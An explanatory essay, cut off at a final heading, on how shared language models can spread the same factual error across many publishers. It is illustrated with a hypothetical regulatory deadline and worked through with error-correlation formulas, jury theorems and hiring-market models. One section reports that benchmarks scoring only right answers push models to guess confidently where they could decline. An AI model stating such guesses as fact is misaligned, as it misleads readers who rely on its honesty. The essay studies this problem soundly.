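# Correlated errors when many publishers draw technical explanations from a few AI models

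## The problem and the steps it depends on

Correlated errors are mistakes that turn up together in sources a reader takes to be separate. They have become a concern in technical publishing because law firms, trade magazines, consultancies, newspapers and technical websites increasingly use language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text that write answers to prompts, to explain regulation, science and engineering. A handful of companies make most of the models in use. If those models make the same mistakes, publishers with no connection to one another can print one error at the same time, and a reader who checks them against each other will find that they agree. ("Publisher" here means any organisation or person that puts explanatory text before readers, a law firm's website included.)

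In a hypothetical case, a financial regulator issues a rule requiring mid-sized companies to file a new report by 30 June. Twenty law firms, trade magazines, consultancies and newspapers publish explanations of the rule. Their writers have no contact with each other, but each drafts with one of three AI models, made by three different companies, and all twenty articles give the deadline as 30 September. That was the deadline in the regulator's proposal a year earlier. All three models were trained on far more legal commentary about the proposal than text from the final rule. A compliance officer who doubts the first article checks four more, finds the same date in each, and files three months late.

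### How a model comes to state a falsehood

A language model writes an answer roughly one word at a time. It computes how likely each possible next word is, given the prompt and the answer so far, and selects one. It learns those probabilities in pretraining, when its developer trains it to predict the next word across a huge body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that none of this text is labeled true or false. The model is given examples of fluent language and approximates them. A later stage, post-training, adjusts the answers, partly to reduce errors. Many products also add retrieval, where the model looks up documents and answers from them instead of from its training alone.

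Language models seldom misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but arbitrary facts such as birthdays and filing dates follow no pattern. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate at sorting statements into valid and invalid, less some correction terms that are usually small. It follows that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

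Post-training could teach a model to decline such questions, but most tests discourage this by awarding a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, its o4-mini model answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly and declined 52%. A scoreboard that counts only right answers ranks o4-mini higher. Newer models have replaced both, but *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a version of the argument published in *Nature* in May 2026, reports that the problem persists in state-of-the-art systems.

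### Why different models might state the same one

All this explains why a model would confidently state a wrong date, but not why three models would state the same one. If anything, it suggests that their answers would differ. When Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different title and year, all wrong. DeepSeek-V3, asked three times for Kalai's birthday, gave three different dates. Pure guesses vary, so if twenty articles all give 30 September, something must be making the models favour that date.

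Shared training text is the obvious candidate. According to a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study cited by Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of the archive's data. The archive supplied more than 80% of the training text for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. These figures are old, and developers don't disclose the details of recent training sets, but there is indirect evidence from newer models. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) examined the malicious web addresses that models produce. Two OpenAI models overlapped in about 80% of the malicious domains. DeepSeek's model and OpenAI's GPT-4o overlapped in 75%, although the two companies collected their data separately. The paper attributes this to the public internet acting as a common source. The example of the invented deadline depends on the same mechanism, a false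 or outdated claim in text that all developers collect.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting errors in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, suggests two causes of correlated errors besides overlapping data. Developers tune their models on human ratings of helpfulness, which may push the models towards similar ways of answering, and the models share a basic design, the transformer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) mentions another possible cause, synthetic data, which is text generated by one model and used to train others. These explanations are still conjectures, but the warning in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) that company name and architecture type are weak signs of independence seems safe. The compliance officer in the deadline case therefore can't infer much about independence from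 seeing three different brands.

### Terms for going wrong together

*Monoculture* is when many decision-makers or writers rely on the same model, or on models that behave alike. The definition includes models that behave alike because, as Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out, systems built on nominally different models can still form a monoculture. *Polyculture* is the opposite, when people rely on sources that err independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) treats the two as ends of a scale, with real markets somewhere between.

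*Co-failure* means that two sources are both wrong on the same question, whether or not they give the same wrong answer. A *shared error* is a co-failure in which both make the same false statement. The three dissertation titles are an example of co-failure without shared error, and anyone who compared them would have seen that something was wrong. Because the twenty deadlines are a shared error, comparing them makes the reader more confident in the false answer.

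*Error correlation* measures how strongly one source's being wrong predicts another's being wrong, and usually falls between 0 and 1. Suppose two models each err on 10% of questions. If their errors were independent, both would err on about 1%. If both err on 5%, the correlation is about 0.44, and if they err on exactly the same questions, it is 1. This correlation depends on how often both models are wrong, not on whether their wrong answers match. Studies differ on whether they account for matching answers, which makes their figures hard to compare. Kim and colleagues take only the questions that both models get wrong and count how often the wrong answers match. On one collection of multiple-choice questions, they matched about 60% of the time, compared with a third if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong options. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* correlates the size and direction of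 errors in probability forecasts, and reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 questions.

Two models can also fail together because a question is hard for everyone. This *shared difficulty* does not require the models to have a common origin. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found that much of the excess agreement in earlier studies shrinks, and some of it reverses, once the comparison accounts for some questions being harder than others. They also found that similarity can go undetected in a pool of very similar models, because a question they all get wrong looks like a hard one. The measured size of a monoculture therefore depends on how one expects independent models to behave. If the regulator in the invented case had tucked the new date into an annex, twenty people working alone without AI might have missed it too. The reader would be misled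 either way, but switching models would help only if the models caused the error.

Similarity in style or viewpoint is different from shared error. Similar prose doesn't establish that articles share an error, and articles in different styles can all give the same wrong date. When Jiang and colleagues had 25 models each write 50 metaphors about time, the answers fell into two main clusters, a larger one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. The repetition may be dull, but the metaphors aren't factual errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared how models explain their answers to statistics exam questions, and found that models from different developers used a common set of concepts with only modest differences in wording. If the concepts are correct, a statistics teacher would want this agreement.

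### The four steps

The worry is a chain, and each link could fail separately.

1. Many publishers use few models.
2. Those models make the same mistakes.
3. The mistakes survive editing and reach print.
4. Readers, other publishers and later models take the repetition as confirmation.

Surveys of writers and records of what firms buy provide evidence on how concentrated model use is. To find out whether models make the same mistakes, researchers put thousands of benchmark questions with known answers to many models, and run smaller tests on regulatory, scientific and engineering material. A strong result on one of these links can partly make up for a weak result on the other. If all twenty publishers used one model, researchers would only need to show that it repeats itself from one request to the next, even if different models err differently. DeepSeek-V3 gave different answers when asked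 repeatedly for Kalai's birthday.

Testing whether errors survive editing requires evidence from published text. This includes surveys that estimate how much published text comes from AI and how accurate it is, and cases where someone has traced a particular error from document to document. An editor who checks the rule itself stops the error at this step, no matter how much the models agree. Trials of remedies are also relevant because they test which checks would catch a shared error.

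One step is that people take repetition as confirmation. Theory can show how much people should trust agreement between sources that share errors, but how much they actually trust it is an empirical question. Traced cases show publishers repeating one another, and feedback experiments test what happens when models' output returns to them through training or search. Much of the writing on this step is argument. In the United Nations University's *The Invisible Handshake* (May 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala warns that repeated errors create a false impression of accuracy, especially when people pass one model's output to another for a second opinion, but offers no measurements. Gradient Institute similarly argues that when all the AI agents in a team share a failure, it looks just like successful corroboration to whoever is supervising them.

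### How few models do writers and firms use?

The most current figures on firms come from Ramp, an American company that handles business spending and can see which AI vendors its customers pay. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 56.8% of businesses on Ramp paid for AI in October 2026. Of all businesses on Ramp, 44.8% paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, so nearly four in five of the firms that pay for AI pay Anthropic. At least 28.6% of businesses, about half of those that pay for AI, must be paying both Anthropic and OpenAI. These firms could check one model against another, though it is unclear how much that would help. Openly released models might bring in more variety, but few businesses use them. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) puts their share at 3.6% of businesses and says even that is probably too high.

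These numbers describe purchases, mostly for programming. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Kharazian could assign to a department. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that the data also exclude free tools, such as Google's Gemini, and AI features inside other software. Writers may well use both. The same page reports that the information sector has the highest adoption of any industry, but that sector includes software as well as publishing.

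Surveys of journalists give more direct evidence about the people who write. Medianet's *Journalists embrace AI despite rising concerns and threat to jobs, report reveals* (2026) reports that 54% of 803 Australian journalists use AI in their work. ChatGPT leads with 66%, followed by Gemini with 35%, presumably as shares of the AI users, since only 54% of all respondents use AI. ChatGPT also leads Gemini in a survey by the media-software company Muck Rack, which had nearly 900 respondents according to The PR Net's *Muck Rack Launches Its State of Journalism 2026 Report* (2026). Matter's *Examining Muck Rack's "State of Journalism in 2026" Report* (2026) gives the figures as 47% for ChatGPT, 22% for Gemini and 12% for Claude. In a survey of nearly 1,900 journalists in 19 markets by Cision, another media-software company, 21% use no AI tools, down from 33% a year before (Abramo, 2026).

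Using a model does not always mean publishing its text, though. Medianet found that journalists mostly use AI to summarise documents (50%), transcribe (46%) and do background research (45%). A summary of the rule could still give a journalist the wrong deadline, but the journalist would then write the sentence containing it and have one more chance to check the date. Digiday's *How publishers from Dow Jones and Business Insider to People Inc. are approaching AI in 2026* reports that half of the publishers surveyed use AI only internally and 38% also use it to make content.

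There appears to be no figure for model use among publishers as a class. The surveys show which tools journalists use, and the spending data show which vendors firms pay, but neither links a model to a published explanation. For law firms' client notes and consultancies' briefings, there is no such survey. There is good evidence that a few companies supply most of the models writers use, but it is unknown how many of twenty real articles on one rule would trace back to the same two or three models.

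### Older common sources

Publishers relied on common sources long before language models. Newspapers printed wire agencies' reports, teachers repeated textbooks, and writers took dates from encyclopedias. An error in any of these spread widely and all at once. But the source was usually identified. A wire story ran with the agency's credit line, so a reader who saw it in five papers could tell that all five were printing one report, and the agency could send a correction to the subscribers that had received the mistake. Textbook publishers could correct errors through errata and new editions. Still, papers dropped credit lines, corrections reached fewer people than the original story, and some textbook errors outlived several editions.

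Press releases can also spread one error to many publishers. Medianet found that 86% of journalists use them as a source of stories, more than use any other source. If twenty articles give the same wrong date, they may all have taken it from one press release, and anyone attributing the error to a model has to rule that out first.

If a wire agency had made the mistake about the deadline, it could have sent all twenty publishers a correction the same afternoon. A model's developer can't do this because it has no list of the articles that took a date from its model. The next version of the model may well produce the correct date, 30 June, while the twenty articles stay online with 30 September.

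## What agreement between sources is worth when their errors are shared

Suppose each of the twenty publishers has a 5% chance of getting a given claim about the new rule wrong. The expected number of articles that get it wrong is 20 × 0.05 = 1, whether or not the errors are independent, because expected values add in either case.

Suppose twenty articles answer the same technical question, and each has a 5% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, there is about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one article is wrong, in which case other articles almost certainly contradict it. The chance that more than half are wrong is about one in two billion. If all twenty instead copy their answer from one source that errs 5% of the time, there is a 5% chance that every article is wrong, and the articles agree with each other whether the answer is right or wrong.

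Correlation doesn't change the average error rate, but it makes the number of wrong articles vary more and makes errors harder to detect by comparing articles. The standard deviation of the number of wrong articles rises from just under 1 to about 4.4. Someone who reads only one article runs a 5% risk either way. The compliance officer read one article and checked four more. If the first is wrong, the chance that the other four are wrong too is about one in 160,000 when errors are independent and 100% when the articles share a source.

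### Two sources

Most real cases fall somewhere between these extremes. For two sources with error probabilities p₁ and p₂ and error correlation ρ,

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)).

If two sources err with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong with probability p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)). The first term is the probability that both would be wrong if their errors were independent. The second follows from the definition of correlation, which is the covariance of the two errors, P(both wrong) − p₁p₂, divided by the product of their standard deviations. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use the formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* to calculate how often two models accept the same false claim. They also point out that two sources can't both be wrong more often than the more accurate one is wrong. If one errs on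 10% of claims and the other on 5%, both are wrong on 0.5% of claims if their errors are independent, and on 5% at most.

If each source is wrong on 5% of claims (p = 0.05) and their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.39, the formula gives the chance that both are wrong as 0.0025 + 0.39 × 0.0475, or about 2.1%, compared with 0.25% for independent sources. When the first source is wrong, the second is wrong 42% of the time. The two disagree on 5.8% of claims instead of 9.5%, so a reader who compares them has fewer chances to notice an error.

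Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the 0.39 figure on a different task, as an average across nine models judging whether one sentence follows from another. Those models erred about a third of the time. Nobody has shown that the figure applies to explanations of regulation with a 5% error rate, so the results below are illustrations.

A second source should persuade a reader less when its errors are correlated with the first's. Suppose each source answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the rule covers foreign subsidiaries, correctly 95% of the time, whichever answer is true. One source that confirms the claim multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.95/0.05 = 19. Two independent sources multiply them by 19 × 19 = 361. Two sources whose errors have a correlation of 0.39 are both right 92.1% of the time and both wrong 2.1% of the time, so their agreement multiplies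 the odds by about 44. A reader who started at even odds would have a 5% chance of being wrong after one source, 0.3% after two independent ones and 2.2% after two correlated ones.

Agreement is better evidence for a deadline than for a yes-or-no claim, because two writers who are both wrong about a deadline can give different dates. If two wrong dates matched 60% of the time, as wrong answers did in Kim and colleagues' multiple-choice data, the two sources would share an error on about 1.3% of claims, and the odds that an agreed date was right would be about 73 to 1. But if both writers' models had learned from the same outdated proposal, nearly all their wrong dates would match and this advantage would disappear.

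### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual argument for trusting many sources comes from the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, state it for an odd number of independent jurors who each vote for the correct verdict with the same probability p, where 1/2 < p < 1. The probability that the majority is correct rises toward 1 as the jury grows. For three jurors, this probability is p³ + 3p²(1−p). If each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time in a jury of three, about 75% in a jury of eleven and about 98% in a jury of 101.

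Condorcet's jury theorem works because, when jurors make mistakes independently, those who are right can outvote those who are wrong. Arrhenius and Markström cite a 1992 result by Ladha that the theorem still holds if the average correlation between votes is low enough. Positive correlation still reduces accuracy, and Kaniovski (2008) proved in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* that enlarging a jury with positively correlated votes can make it less accurate until it reaches a certain size.

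Jurors who never confer can still cast correlated votes. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, explain that any common cause of the votes can have this effect, including the evidence everyone saw or the heat in the courtroom. If we look at a single case and hold its evidence fixed, the votes might be independent, but the jurors might no longer be more often right than wrong. If an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on the security footage, most jurors will convict, and adding jurors makes a wrong majority more likely. Across all cases, the jurors are competent on average, but their errors are correlated. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that the theorem's two assumptions, independence and competence, can't plausibly hold at once. In their own version of the theorem, which allows for some misleading cases, larger groups do better but never become infallible.

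The three models in the deadline example are like those jurors, and a fourth model trained on the same text would probably also answer 30 September.

Some dependence is harmless to a majority, though. Dietrich and Spiekermann discuss a model in which each voter either follows an opinion leader or judges independently. The majority of a very large group still ends up right as long as the probability of following stays below 1 − 1/(2p), which is about 47% when everyone is right 95% of the time. In this model the correlation between two followers is the square of the probability of following, so a correlation of 0.39 means following about 62% of the time, which is over the limit. The majority of a huge crowd is then wrong whenever the leader is, which is 5% of the time, the same as for one source. But even when the leader is wrong, about seven in twenty sources would give the right answer, and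 a reader who compared enough articles would see them.

### The effective number of sources

A common way to summarise all this is to ask how many independent sources would be worth as much as the correlated ones. Among n independent sources, the share that is wrong on a claim has a variance of p(1−p)/n. If every pair has correlation ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n−1)ρ. The correlated sources therefore have the same variance as a smaller number of independent ones:

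effective number = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ).

For twenty sources with ρ = 0.39, the formula gives 20/8.41, or the equivalent of about 2.4 independent sources. Kohli took the formula from survey statistics, where people in the same household or district tend to give similar answers and so provide less information than the same number of people chosen independently.

As n grows, the effective number of sources approaches 1/ρ, which here is about 2.6. Adding sources shrinks the part of the variance that comes from their individual errors, (1−ρ)/n, but not the part that comes from their shared errors, ρ. Five such sources count as 2.0 independent ones, and a thousand would still fall short of 2.6. The table shows how much these results depend on the borrowed figure.

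| Error correlation | Two sources both wrong | Odds multiplier when two agree | Effective number of twenty sources | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 361 | 20 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 125 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 76 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.39 | 2.1% | 44 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.7 | 3.6% | 26 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 5% | 19 | 1 | 1 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that the upper limits on the combined precision of sources supplying numerical estimates "tend to be remarkably low". Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, proved a similar limit for language models answering true-or-false questions, where each model's chance of error depends partly on a hidden difficulty that all the models face. Some error remains even with infinitely many models and the best possible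 way of combining their answers. At a 5% error rate and a correlation of 0.39, their formula gives a minimum error of about 2.7%, so adding any number of models would remove less than half of the errors.

The effective number of sources is based on an average correlation, so it can hide a valuable source. Suppose nineteen publishers copy one model and the twentieth reads the official rule. The model and the twentieth publisher are each wrong 5% of the time, independently of each other. The average correlation across all pairs is 0.9, and the formula gives 1.1 effective sources, so the twentieth publisher appears to add almost nothing. But when the other nineteen are wrong, it contradicts them 95% of the time. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) raises this problem for panels of AI judges, where an extra source of evidence may matter only on a small, identifiable set of questions.

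### When everyone is wrong at once

Pairwise correlation also doesn't determine how often all twenty articles are wrong at once. That frequency can differ greatly between two sets of publishers with the same error rate and the same correlation between any two members.

In one hypothetical case, about 2% of claims are traps, such as a date that changed between the proposal and the final rule, and every publisher gets every trap wrong. On other claims, each publisher errs independently about 3% of the time. Each publisher's overall error rate is then 5%, the correlation between any two publishers' errors is 0.39, and all twenty are wrong on 2% of claims. In a second case, there are no traps, and claims range from easy to hard along a smooth curve (a beta distribution) chosen to give the same error rate and correlation. All twenty are then wrong on only 0.08% of claims, about one in 1,200. If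 the compliance officer's first article is wrong, the chance that the next four are also wrong is 40% with traps and 12% without them.

Chen (2026) proved in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that pairwise correlations are not enough to calculate how often three or more sources all fail together, so that rate has to be measured directly. The rate also limits how much a reader can gain by choosing among the sources, since no vote or selection rule can pick a right answer that none of them gave.

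When traps are possible, unanimous agreement among many sources can be weaker evidence than agreement among a few. In the example with traps, two sources that agree on a yes-or-no claim multiply the odds that it is true by about 44, and so do three. Five multiply them by 42, and all twenty by only 26. If the claim is true, at least one of twenty publishers will mistakenly deny it nearly half the time, but in a trap nobody dissents. Unanimity among many publishers therefore starts to suggest a trap. Without traps, agreement among all twenty would multiply the odds by about 960, so a reader who doesn't know whether traps are possible can't tell how much unanimity is worth.

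Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues found the same effect in police line-ups in *Too good to be true* (2016). They assumed that a witness normally picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time, but that a small share of line-ups are biased, so that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If 1% of line-ups are biased and the suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent beforehand, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. They connect this to a rule in the Talmud that a defendant went free if all the judges of the Sanhedrin found him guilty.

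In the example with traps, twenty agreeing articles are still better evidence than one, so a reader need not distrust every claim they agree on. The decline also depends on traps catching every publisher. If one publisher in ten reliably checked the official text, twenty articles would be much less likely to agree on an error.

### Accuracy against independence

Independence between sources helps only if they are reasonably accurate. Two independent sources that each err on 14.5% of claims are both wrong on 2.1% of them, the same rate as two sources with 5% error rates and an error correlation of 0.39. Replacing that correlated pair with independent sources that each err 20% of the time would raise the joint error rate to 4%, and a reader with time for only one source would encounter errors four times as often.

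A very good common source can therefore be better than many poor independent ones. Suppose twenty publishers could either all rely on one source that is right 99% of the time or each work alone and be right 80% of the time. An average of 0.2 articles per claim would be wrong with the common source, and four without it. A reader who took the majority view of five independent articles on a yes-or-no claim would be right 94% of the time, and would have to read thirteen to do better than the common source, which few people would do for something like a filing rule. The drawback of the common source is that on 1% of claims every article is wrong, and comparing them can't reveal the error.

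Accuracy also takes time. Arrhenius and Markström compare one person who spends all the available hours on a question with three people who split them. Suppose competence starts at 50% and rises by ten percentage points per hour. One person with three hours reaches 80%. Three people with an hour each reach 60%, and their majority is right only 64.8% of the time. In this setup, the group is more accurate than the one person only if working together makes its members learn more than twice as fast. By the same reasoning, one careful explanation of the rule that all twenty publishers reprint could serve readers better than twenty hurried ones, provided the time saved goes into checking it.

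The best balance between accuracy and independence depends on how many sources someone will consult. Turkmen and colleagues proved that picking the most accurate models is best when errors are independent. When errors are correlated within types of forecaster, *Optimal Forecasting Groups* shows that the most accurate type should be in the majority in a small group, while the type whose members' errors overlap least should dominate a large one. Chen's tests of real models suggest that weak members can make a group less accurate. Across all 455 trios from a pool of fifteen models, a majority vote did worse on average than the trio's best member, by ten percentage points on the harder questions. But when Chen compared models of similar quality, a mixed group beat repeated answers from the best model by 2.7 points.

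One advantage of a shared error is that a single discovery can fix it everywhere. Suppose twenty publishers each cover the same 100 claims, with a 5% error rate. About 100 of their 2,000 statements will be false, whether these are 100 separate mistakes or five mistakes from a common source, each printed twenty times. Suppose also that each false statement has a 10% chance of being noticed by someone among that publisher's readers. If the mistakes are separate, about ten get corrected and 90 remain. With a common source, the chance that at least one of the twenty readerships notices a given mistake is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If that discovery leads to a correction in all twenty articles, about 12 false statements remain on average.

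The 10% is invented, and it is probably too high for the common source, because readers who check a suspicious date and find it in every other article may drop the matter. If the chance of noticing fell to 1%, about 82 of the 100 false statements would survive. The benefit also depends on the correction reaching every publisher. A wire agency can arrange that, but if each publisher corrects only what its own readers report, 90 false statements remain at a 10% chance of detection, whether the mistakes are separate or come from the common source.

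## Economic and philosophical models of monoculture

Each publisher chooses its own AI model, and the model that is best for each may not be best for the group. Economists have studied this problem mostly in hiring, where firms use error-prone rankings to pick from one pool of candidates. Nobody in this literature models explanations of regulation, so any conclusions about publishers have to be inferred, and the best-known result applies poorly to publishing.

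### Two firms and one shared ranking

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model two firms that each hire one person. A given candidate is worth the same to both firms, but neither can observe that value. Each firm chooses between a private ranking, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, and an algorithmic ranking that is more accurate but identical for every firm that uses it. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

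Their theorem assumes, first, that when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about the top candidate, the first candidate on either list is better on average than the second candidate on that list. It also assumes that the firm that hires second does better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, however accurate the private rankings are, there is a more accurate shared ranking that each firm prefers to use whatever the other does, even though the two hires would be better on average if both firms used private rankings.

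Suppose the candidates are A, B and C, worth 2, 1 and 0. The rankings follow the Mallows model, one of those the paper analyses, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking φ times less likely. If φ is 2 for the private rankings, the correct order, ABC, has a probability of 8/21, ACB and BAC have 4/21 each, BCA and CAB have 2/21 each, and CBA has 1/21. A private ranking therefore puts A first with probability 12/21, or 57.1%. If φ is 2.2 for the shared ranking, that ranking puts A first with probability 60.2%.

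The firm that hires first gets a candidate worth 1.478 on average from the shared ranking and 1.429 from a private one. If both firms use the shared ranking, the firm that hires second has to take the second name on the list. That candidate is worth 1.000 on average, no better than a random pick from the three. With private rankings, the second firm judges the candidates independently and will usually hire A if the first firm passed A over by mistake, so its hire is worth 1.054 on average. Sharing therefore lowers the second firm's average by slightly more (0.054) than it raises the first firm's (0.049).

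Since each firm is equally likely to go first, its prospects are the average of the two positions:

| Rankings used | Average value of each firm's hire | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Both private | 1.241 each | 2.483 |
| One shared, one private | 1.282 with the shared ranking, 1.227 with the private one | 2.509 |
| Both shared | 1.239 each | 2.478 |

A firm does better with the shared ranking whether its competitor uses it (1.239 against 1.227) or not (1.282 against 1.241). So both adopt it, and both end up slightly worse off than if neither had (1.239 against 1.241). Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can lengthen everyone's journey.

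The loss in this example is only 0.2%, and with these private rankings it arises only if the shared ranking puts A first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. The firms would not both adopt a less accurate shared ranking, and a more accurate one would offset the loss from sharing. Kleinberg and Raghavan report a loss of about 4% in one case with three candidates, and in an example with three firms each firm gets about 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under another standard ranking model, Plackett-Luce, sharing has no effect. They also construct cases in which the total value goes from positive to negative, but these require candidates who cost a firm more than they produce.

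The paradox depends on the second firm having to move down the list, but two publishers can print the same reading of a rule. Suppose a rule has three readings, one of them correct. If both publishers switch from private rankings to the shared one, each prints the correct reading 60.2% of the time instead of 57.1%. This suggests that the theorem gives no reason to expect average accuracy to fall when publishers adopt a better common model. But the chance that both print the same wrong reading rises from about 10% to 40%, so the loss falls on readers who compare articles.

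### Systems that share parts

The twenty publishers in the deadline case used three models rather than one. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) extended the idea of monoculture to different systems built from the same parts. Their "component-sharing hypothesis" is that systems with common training data or a common underlying model will fail the same people more often. They measure this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if failures were independent. If two systems each fail 10% of people and both fail the same 5%, the ratio is 5. The highest possible ratio depends on the systems' accuracy. Two systems whose failures overlap completely score 10 if each fails 10% of people, but only 2 if each fails half.

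To test the effect of shared data, researchers trained small models on records such as 1,000 German credit contracts and American census responses. Each model predicted something different about the same person, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. The models either all learned from the same sample of people or each learned from a separate sample of the same population. Models trained on the same sample generally failed more people in common. Error rates were nearly identical in the two conditions, so anyone checking only each model's accuracy would have missed the difference. In some runs the effect disappeared or reversed.

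The two conditions also converged as the samples grew. This may matter for language models, because their developers collect enormous samples of the same web. If the result carries over, two companies that gather their data separately could be in much the same position as two that share a dataset.

The experiments on shared models gave mixed results. The researchers built classifiers to detect earrings and necklaces in celebrity photographs. Some started from CLIP, a general-purpose image model, while others were trained only on the celebrity photographs. The hypothesis predicts more shared failures among the classifiers built on CLIP, but those trained from scratch had the most. The researchers suspect that these had all picked up quirks of the one small dataset. In tests on text, the classifiers that left the underlying language model unchanged shared the most failures, as predicted. However,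 a method that left 99.92% of the model's parameters unchanged produced about as many shared failures as one that retrained all of them.

The tasks were different, so a person whom every model failed had not received the same wrong answer several times. The experiments therefore provide evidence about whether models fail the same people, but they don't test whether models make the same errors. Correlations measured between language models answering the same questions are better evidence for explanatory text.

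### When many independent rankings help

In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2023) found that the small advantage of independent rankings in the two-firm model can become very large with many firms. In their model, a firm's estimate of an applicant is the true value plus a random error. Under monoculture, all firms share one estimate of each applicant, and under polyculture, each firm has its own. There are more applicants than jobs. Firms make offers to everyone whose estimate is above a cutoff, applicants accept the offer they like best, and the cutoff settles where the jobs are exactly filled.

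Under polyculture an applicant needs only one firm to overrate them, so their outcome depends on the highest estimate any firm makes of them. Selecting people this way works if very large errors are rare enough, as they are under a bell curve, because the highest of many scores is then fairly predictable. The highest of ten draws from a standard bell curve has a standard deviation of about 0.59, and the highest of a thousand about 0.35. Everyone therefore gets a similar boost from luck, and true value makes the difference. Peng and Garg proved that as the number of firms grows, applicants above a certain true value become almost certain to find a job and those below it almost certain not to, however noisy each firm's estimates are. The result resembles Condorcet's jury theorem on majority voting.

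The conclusion reverses when extreme errors are more common. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, proved that with long-tailed errors, independent rankings select people at random, because an applicant's highest score then mostly reflects a large error in their favor. Whether independent rankings find the best candidates or pick them at random therefore depends on how often firms make extreme errors, which is hard to observe.

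Neither limit seems to apply directly to publishing, because publishing has no fixed number of places. In the hiring model, the cutoff is higher under polyculture, which keeps the number of hires constant. Publishers' standards don't rise in a similar way when there are more publishers. A false claim gets into print if one publisher believes it, so twenty independent publishers should print a greater variety of errors than twenty that share a source. But the independent publishers are also more likely to print the right date somewhere.

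The reversal may still apply when a search engine or a hurried reader chooses the most confident explanation, because this in effect selects the highest of many scores. Language models can state a false date with complete confidence, which suggests a long-tailed distribution of errors more than a bell curve. Choosing the most confident of many independent articles could then favour one that is confidently wrong, whereas comparing them all would expose the disagreement.

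### A limit on the loss

Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) left open how large the loss could be when firms choose freely. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2025) proved that the best possible assignment of rankings produces at most twice the total value of the worst equilibrium. An equilibrium is a state in which no firm would gain by changing its own choice, and the ratio between the two totals is called the "price of anarchy". The result covers any number of firms and any mix of shared and private rankings, such as twenty firms spread over three vendors.

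The proof compares the best assignment with any equilibrium. It divides the candidates hired under the best assignment into those whom an earlier firm would already have taken in the equilibrium and those who would still have been available. If the first group accounts for at least half of the best assignment's total value, the equilibrium is also worth at least half that total, because its firms hire those same candidates. Otherwise, the second group accounts for at least half. The firms could then have switched, one at a time, to the rankings they use in the best assignment, and their combined expected value from switching would have been at least half the total. No firm wants to switch in an equilibrium, so the firms must already be doing at least as well.

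Losses can come close to this limit. Suppose only two candidates in a huge pool have any value, one worth 1 and the other slightly less, and firms can use either of two shared rankings. The first always puts the best candidate at the top and orders everyone else at random. The second always puts both valuable candidates in the top n places, where n is the number of firms. If all the firms used the second ranking, they would hire both. But each firm prefers the first, because the firm drawn to pick first is then certain to get the best candidate. As a result, the other valuable candidate is almost never hired.

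The limit depends on two assumptions that publishing could easily break. The first is that no candidate is worth less than zero, but a false deadline can be worse for a reader than no article. The second is that the rankings are at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if the right order is only 80% as likely as the wrong one, the maximum ratio rises from 2 to about 2.6, and with arbitrary rankings the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. Models that learned mainly from an outdated proposal will nearly always rank 30 September above 30 June, so the theorem hardly limits the loss on that question, however well the models do on others.

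### The case for pooling
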